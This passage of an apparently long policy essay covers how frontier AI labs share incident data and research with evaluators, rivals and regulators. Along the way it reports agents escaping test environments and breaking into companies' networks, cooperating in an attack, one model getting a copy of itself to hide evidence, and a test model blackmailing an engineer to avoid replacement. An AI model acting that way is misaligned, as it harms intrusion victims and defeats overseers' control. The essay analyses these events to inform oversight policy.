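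In both accidents, somebody knew of the danger beforehand, but people using the same procedure or equipment did not. The accidents are therefore stronger examples of preventable harm than the Irregular cases, in which apparently nobody knew. OpenAI's unheeded warnings resemble the accidents more closely than the Irregular cases do.

A confidential reporting system would be harder to run for frontier AI than for aviation. An airline pilot's report is one of thousands, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report that hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack, and rivals would soon guess which one did. Confidentiality might help individual employees more than it helps companies. Someone on call at a lab could report that a test should have been stopped without first convincing a manager who wanted it finished.

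Frontier labs would also have to report events that did no lasting harm. Google did not disclose its incidents partly because Gemini had damaged nothing and had stopped by itself, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Under that standard, the United crew would not have had to report their 1974 incident.

### Lawsuits, attackers and bad headlines

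A lab that reports an incident may be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Entering a computer system without permission can also be a crime, and the companies whose systems Claude and Gemini entered might never have found out on their own. The legal risk is hard to assess because in early August Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

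Aviation protects people who report honest mistakes, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The designers of a similar scheme for AI would have to decide whether an agent's break-in counts as a crime or an accident when no human intended it. Whatever they decide, fear of a lawsuit is a poor reason to withhold information from the victims, whom the lab has wronged and who may still have exposed passwords. That fear is a somewhat better reason to leave opinions about blame out of an early public account, which can still give the facts.

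Disclosure could also help criminals. An incident report may reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, or a weakness at the organisation the agents attacked. The usual practice in computer security is to repair a flaw before publishing it, and OpenAI followed it. It reported a flaw privately to the software's maker on 6 July. By 28 July, according to Willison, the maker had released an update whose notes credited OpenAI's staff with finding eight flaws. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

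That order works when someone can repair the flaw, as it did here. It does not stop criminals from learning that groups of agents can carry out a serious attack together, which OpenAI expects them to copy. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and published a detailed timeline of it in July. By staying silent, OpenAI would have kept little from criminals and left companies that needed to prepare knowing less about what they faced. There was even less to hide in the Irregular cases, because the fault was an internet connection that has since been closed.

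Labs' main objection to sharing incident data is probably that the public punishes whoever speaks first. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The first round of stories was about Claude, and many headlines made it sound as though the model had done this to real engineers. A month later, Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several developers, in which models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail in most runs.

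The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape, but Anthropic said that someone had left internet access open and that Claude never deliberately tried to get out. The Irish Times reported that after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development of their technology. He did not make the same demand of Google, which by then knew about its own cases.

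Anthropic kept reporting after the coverage. It published more unflattering results in August 2025 and disclosed three break-ins the following July, which suggests that a lab can withstand bad press. It is less clear what its competitors concluded from this.

Reporting together would weaken the penalty for disclosure. Irregular had told the affected labs by the end of July. If all four had published on the same day in August, with Irregular explaining the common cause, no single company would have stood out, and the public would have understood the problem six weeks earlier. Each lab would have had to trust the others not to back out, but a shared supplier is well placed to coordinate a joint release.

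Withholding incident data can also harm a lab if the incident becomes public anyway. OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting the Medicare incident led to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notification in future and said the company would support mandatory reporting. Australia has set up a task force and is considering further regulation.

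If being found out harms a lab's reputation three times as much as confessing, a lab that cares only about its reputation does better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one in three. Journalists, independent researchers and victims uncovered many of the 2026 incidents, so that chance doesn't look small. But Google's delay seems to have brought it little press coverage beyond what it would have faced in July, which suggests that being found out may do only modestly more harm than confessing when the victims have already been told. Nobody can estimate the chance of discovery from the known cases, because they exclude the incidents that labs have kept quiet.

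## Opening research to some recipients and not to others

A lab that keeps its research from the public can still show parts of it to a few of its own staff, an outside evaluator, a rival or a regulator. Yudkowsky's adequate level of closure already required the project to decide which of its own members needed to know something. He had little reason to consider sharing with outsiders, since in his plan the project would end the race itself. If a lab has no such plan, outsiders may be able to do more with some information than the lab can.

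| Recipient | What the lab might disclose | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| A silo inside the lab | Code, training methods, early ideas | Staff change employers |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models, training records, interviews with staff | Evaluators work for several labs, or later join one |
| Rival labs, in confidence | Ways around safeguards, signs of attack, dangerous capabilities | A rival uses it to build stronger models |
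| Regulators | Incident reports, risk assessments, safety plans | Officials pass it on, or hackers steal it |
| The public | Whatever is safe in anyone's hands | Everyone already has it |

A lab can reasonably restrict capability insights to the team that uses them, since they help few people outside it. Incident reports need a wider audience, as OpenAI's unheeded warnings of May 2026 showed. A lab can also tell some recipients before others. If it tells rival labs about a new jailbreak before it tells the public, they can fix their own models before criminals learn the jailbreak.

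### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. METR (2026) said in its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that such tests may no longer be enough. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model seemed to behave much better, METR thought, only someone with deep access to OpenAI's internal systems could tell whether the company had fixed the problem or had trained a model that was better at hiding it.

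On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a legally non-binding pledge at the White House. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company is to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls and monitoring work.

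OpenAI went further than the pledge required, but not as far as Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November, names four organisations that will work with the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine four claims:

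1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results when deciding on a release. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

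Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

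Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give the company so much control over what the investigators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October, when it asked for roughly the access an employee studying the same questions would have. Mowshowitz also concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes the pilot and hopes it will lead to something better.

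Closure justifies some of these limits. Six visitors don't need to learn a training method that has nothing to do with subversion, because it is a capability insight, and readers of Apollo's reports don't need the code behind each finding. But choosing whom the evaluators meet gives OpenAI influence over what they find, and it protects few secrets if the evaluators keep what they hear confidential and ask only about the agreed questions. The leaders who missed the warnings in May would also not have known which employees the evaluators should meet.

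Evaluators could also carry information between labs. Apollo, for example, has tested models for Google DeepMind, and its staff will remember what they learn at one company when they visit the next. OpenAI's protocol provides for a secure workspace on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But under strict confidentiality, an evaluator that found the same dangerous fault at two labs could not warn either about the other. NASA's analysts can warn whoever is able to fix an urgent hazard without revealing who reported it, and evaluators' contracts could allow the same.

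### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between rival labs is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another about risks from frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

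- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at hacking, acting autonomously or helping to make biological weapons

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For instance, a company can use a rival's report of a jailbreak to train its own model to resist the attack or to improve its tests.

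A lab that shares risky research can try to limit spillover by restricting how recipients use it, but compliance is hard to check. If a company learns that its rival's agents can work unattended for a week, knowing that this is possible may influence its capability researchers' work without anyone noticing, perhaps even the researchers themselves.

Methods for training well-behaved models do not fit easily into any of the three categories, although safety research is one of the permitted uses. The agreement therefore covers dangerous abilities and attacks on models much better than it covers the techniques a lab might keep to itself.

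Little is known about how companies have used the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum claimed that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no examples or figures. The list of updates in *FMF Information Sharing* ends that month, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it does not show whether members used the channel to warn one another during the summer. They probably could have, since an agent that escapes from a test and enters another company's network has shown at least one capability of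 concern.

The Forum's best-documented use has been to protect the labs' secrets. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share signs of unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

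There is a real safety reason for this. In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, warned Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The companies also have a lot of money at stake. An anonymous source told reporters that American officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars in profit each year. Companies are probably most willing to use a confidential channel when the information protects their own income, so this example provides little evidence about whether they would use it to give a rival a valuable safety technique.

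*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a discussion of labs' unpublished safety research, points out that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, it will be enforced. It also suggests that the Forum could still be useful. A lab's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send other labs a worrying result that they would never let them publish, because private disclosure carries less risk of bad headlines.

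Another weakness is that neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely and existing members more cautious.

Three of the members have also begun to work together more closely. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three had discussed a standards body before Amodei called publicly for coordination. They hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic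 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could agree on common tests and a common form for incident reports, but making a member delay a profitable model would be much harder.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any contract between competitors, so courts treat only some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal *per se*. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the companies cannot defend it by explaining their good intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

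An exchange of safety findings should normally fall under the rule of reason. If Anthropic tells Google how it stopped an agent from escaping, both can still sell whatever they like at any price, and customers may get better products. The exchange becomes riskier if it reveals prices, costs or release dates, which competitors could use to coordinate. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason for this.

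An agreement to pause carries much more legal risk. Suppose four labs agree that if any of them finds a certain dangerous ability, all will stop developing that type of model until they have adequate safeguards. That is an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence because it can raise prices just as price-fixing does. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be much of a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

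A lab that stops alone does not have this problem, since section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic could pause its releases in November without consulting a competition lawyer about its rivals. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project and assist it carried more legal risk. Felstead points out that the promise to stop might count as a unilateral act, but that the other project would presumably have to accept the help, which would create an agreement.

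He proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees qualifying research ventures a hearing under the rule of reason. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.
- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about digital threats.
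- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

The research act also limits the damages a successful plaintiff can collect. Antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their loss, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the labs $3 billion. Under the act, the labs would owe $1 billion. New guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but they would not stop customers from suing.

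Antitrust law gives labs a better excuse for not agreeing to pause than for withholding safety information. The Forum's members have shared information since 2025 under rules that their lawyers designed to comply with antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter labs from working together. This is plausible for an ambitious joint project, but less so for a phone call about a faulty test network.

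A government could also impose the pause itself. If a law required all the companies to stop, they would not be colluding, but officials would need to know enough about the labs' work to write such a law.

### What labs must tell regulators

Several governments already require frontier developers to report serious incidents. The main deadlines differ considerably:

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
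|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under SB 53, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This second requirement is one of the few that inform officials about models before release.

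The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Overlapping laws don't necessarily require separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's safety document for both California and the EU.

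The events of 2026 exposed gaps in these laws. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only in limited circumstances. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials did not think the Hugging Face attack met the threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation, nor do they require developers to share the lessons with other labs.

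The deadlines also begin only when a lab knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so they would not have helped Anthropic notice its first break-in sooner. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which records labs must keep and making it easier to trace an agent's actions back to its developer. It also wants reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

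The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near misses and prefers to leave lesser events to voluntary channels. It argues that broad duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that companies will share fewer early warnings if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but the concern that companies would be less candid is reasonable.

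The summer's events still support GovAI's position. All four labs that were Irregular's clients had voluntary channels available, but the public did not hear about Google's cases until journalists found them. Too many reports would be easier to fix than too few, because a regulator can raise the threshold after seeing what comes in but cannot learn from reports it never receives.

A reporting duty works better if companies can report honestly without being ruined for it. In November, California sued OpenAI, citing an incident that the state had not required the company to report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called that incident, the Hugging Face attack, one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Whatever the merits of the case, other labs' lawyers will notice. GovAI suggests trying a safe harbour for early, candid reports,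 much like the protection that American pilots have had since the 1970s.

### The case against informing governments

Yudkowsky expected disaster if several governments obtained the code, which gives a lab good reason to withhold it from them. Bostrom worried that even a lab that keeps its code secret makes nationalisation easier if it is open about its capabilities, because a government is more likely to take over a project when it knows how much it has achieved.

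Officials need to know what the labs are training and what has gone wrong before they can set a sensible limit on training or negotiate one with China. The view behind the 2017 plan was that a government could do little with such information except interfere. The labs cannot reasonably take that view in 2026, because many of their own staff asked Washington for help in the July petition.

A regulator could also help Anthropic find out whether it has the lead that its promise to slow down depends on. If every lab reported confidentially to the regulator, the regulator could tell Anthropic that it was far ahead without revealing what the others had built. The regulator would have to answer carefully, because a lab that learns its rivals are close may speed up.

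None of this requires giving a government the code. A regulator mostly needs to know in broad terms what a model can do, which safeguards it has, what has gone wrong and whether the lab is about to start a much larger training run. If inspectors need to see code or training records, they can do so at the lab, as Apollo's staff will at OpenAI. Yudkowsky fears several governments having a copy of the same AGI, which is a reason for good security but hardly for withholding incident reports.

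#### Leaks

Information can spread once it reaches an official. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it lets the state pass them to the federal government and other agencies. Foreign spies may also find a government office easier to break into than a lab. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer, because companies that are unsure will volunteer less.

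The risk of theft is a reason for labs to choose carefully what they report. A rival that steals an incident report learns that a safeguard failed, while one that steals a list of training methods may save months of work. Regulators seldom need to know the training methods. Results on unreleased models fall between the two in sensitivity, and a lab can report them as coarse thresholds, as Shevlane and colleagues suggested.

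Governments may also fail to use information they already have, as Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email about Medicare showed. Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of models like Mythos had followed a visible trend for nearly two years and should not have surprised anyone, yet few policymakers seemed aware of the trend. More reports would help only if a regulator also hired people who could understand them.

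#### Capture

A regulator that relies on companies for information, expertise and future jobs may come to serve them. It could adopt safety rules that only the largest labs can afford, or accept weak evidence because its staff get on well with the people who supply it. Some of the companies' employees would rather write the rules themselves, including John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed the July petition. He wanted labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

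But secrecy makes regulatory capture easier. An official who sees only what a lab volunteers depends on that lab far more than one who can demand records or send in an inspector. The White House pledge, for example, leaves each company to arrange its own outside assessment. A lab would also find it harder to win over separate regulators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels than a single one, particularly if they published summaries that outsiders could check.

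#### Seizure

The fear of government seizure is harder to answer. The American government already treats frontier models as national assets, so a federal official who reads that a lab has nearly automated its own research might decide to take over the project and speed it up. The lab would then have helped make the race faster and add a more powerful competitor to it.

Secrecy probably could not prevent a government takeover for long. Frontier labs sell their models to the public, build enormous data centres and already brief federal agencies voluntarily, so a government that wanted to take one over would know where to find it. A lab might hide an unreleased model for some months, but a government that then learned of it from a disaster or a whistleblower could react more harshly than one that had received regular reports.

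In the three-lab example, total risk was 20.6% when one lab kept its safety technique to itself and 5.9% when all three used it. Suppose that informing the government makes a rule requiring the technique ten percentage points more likely, and that a seizure would lead to a rushed national project with a total risk of 40%. Staying silent is then safer only if informing the government also makes seizure at least 7.6 points more likely. If the government has no interest in making rules, informing it could add almost nothing to the chance of a rule, and even a small added chance of seizure would make silence safer.

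By this reasoning, a lab that distrusts the present administration should be more careful about what it tells the federal government than about what it tells California or the EU, neither of which could easily seize it. California may pass a report on to federal officials, but a report about a failed safeguard would give them much less reason to take over the lab than a detailed account of its strongest unreleased model would. When a lab reports its most dangerous capabilities, it can also publish the broad facts about them, so that Congress, the courts and the public know what it has built and a president cannot take the lab over quietly.
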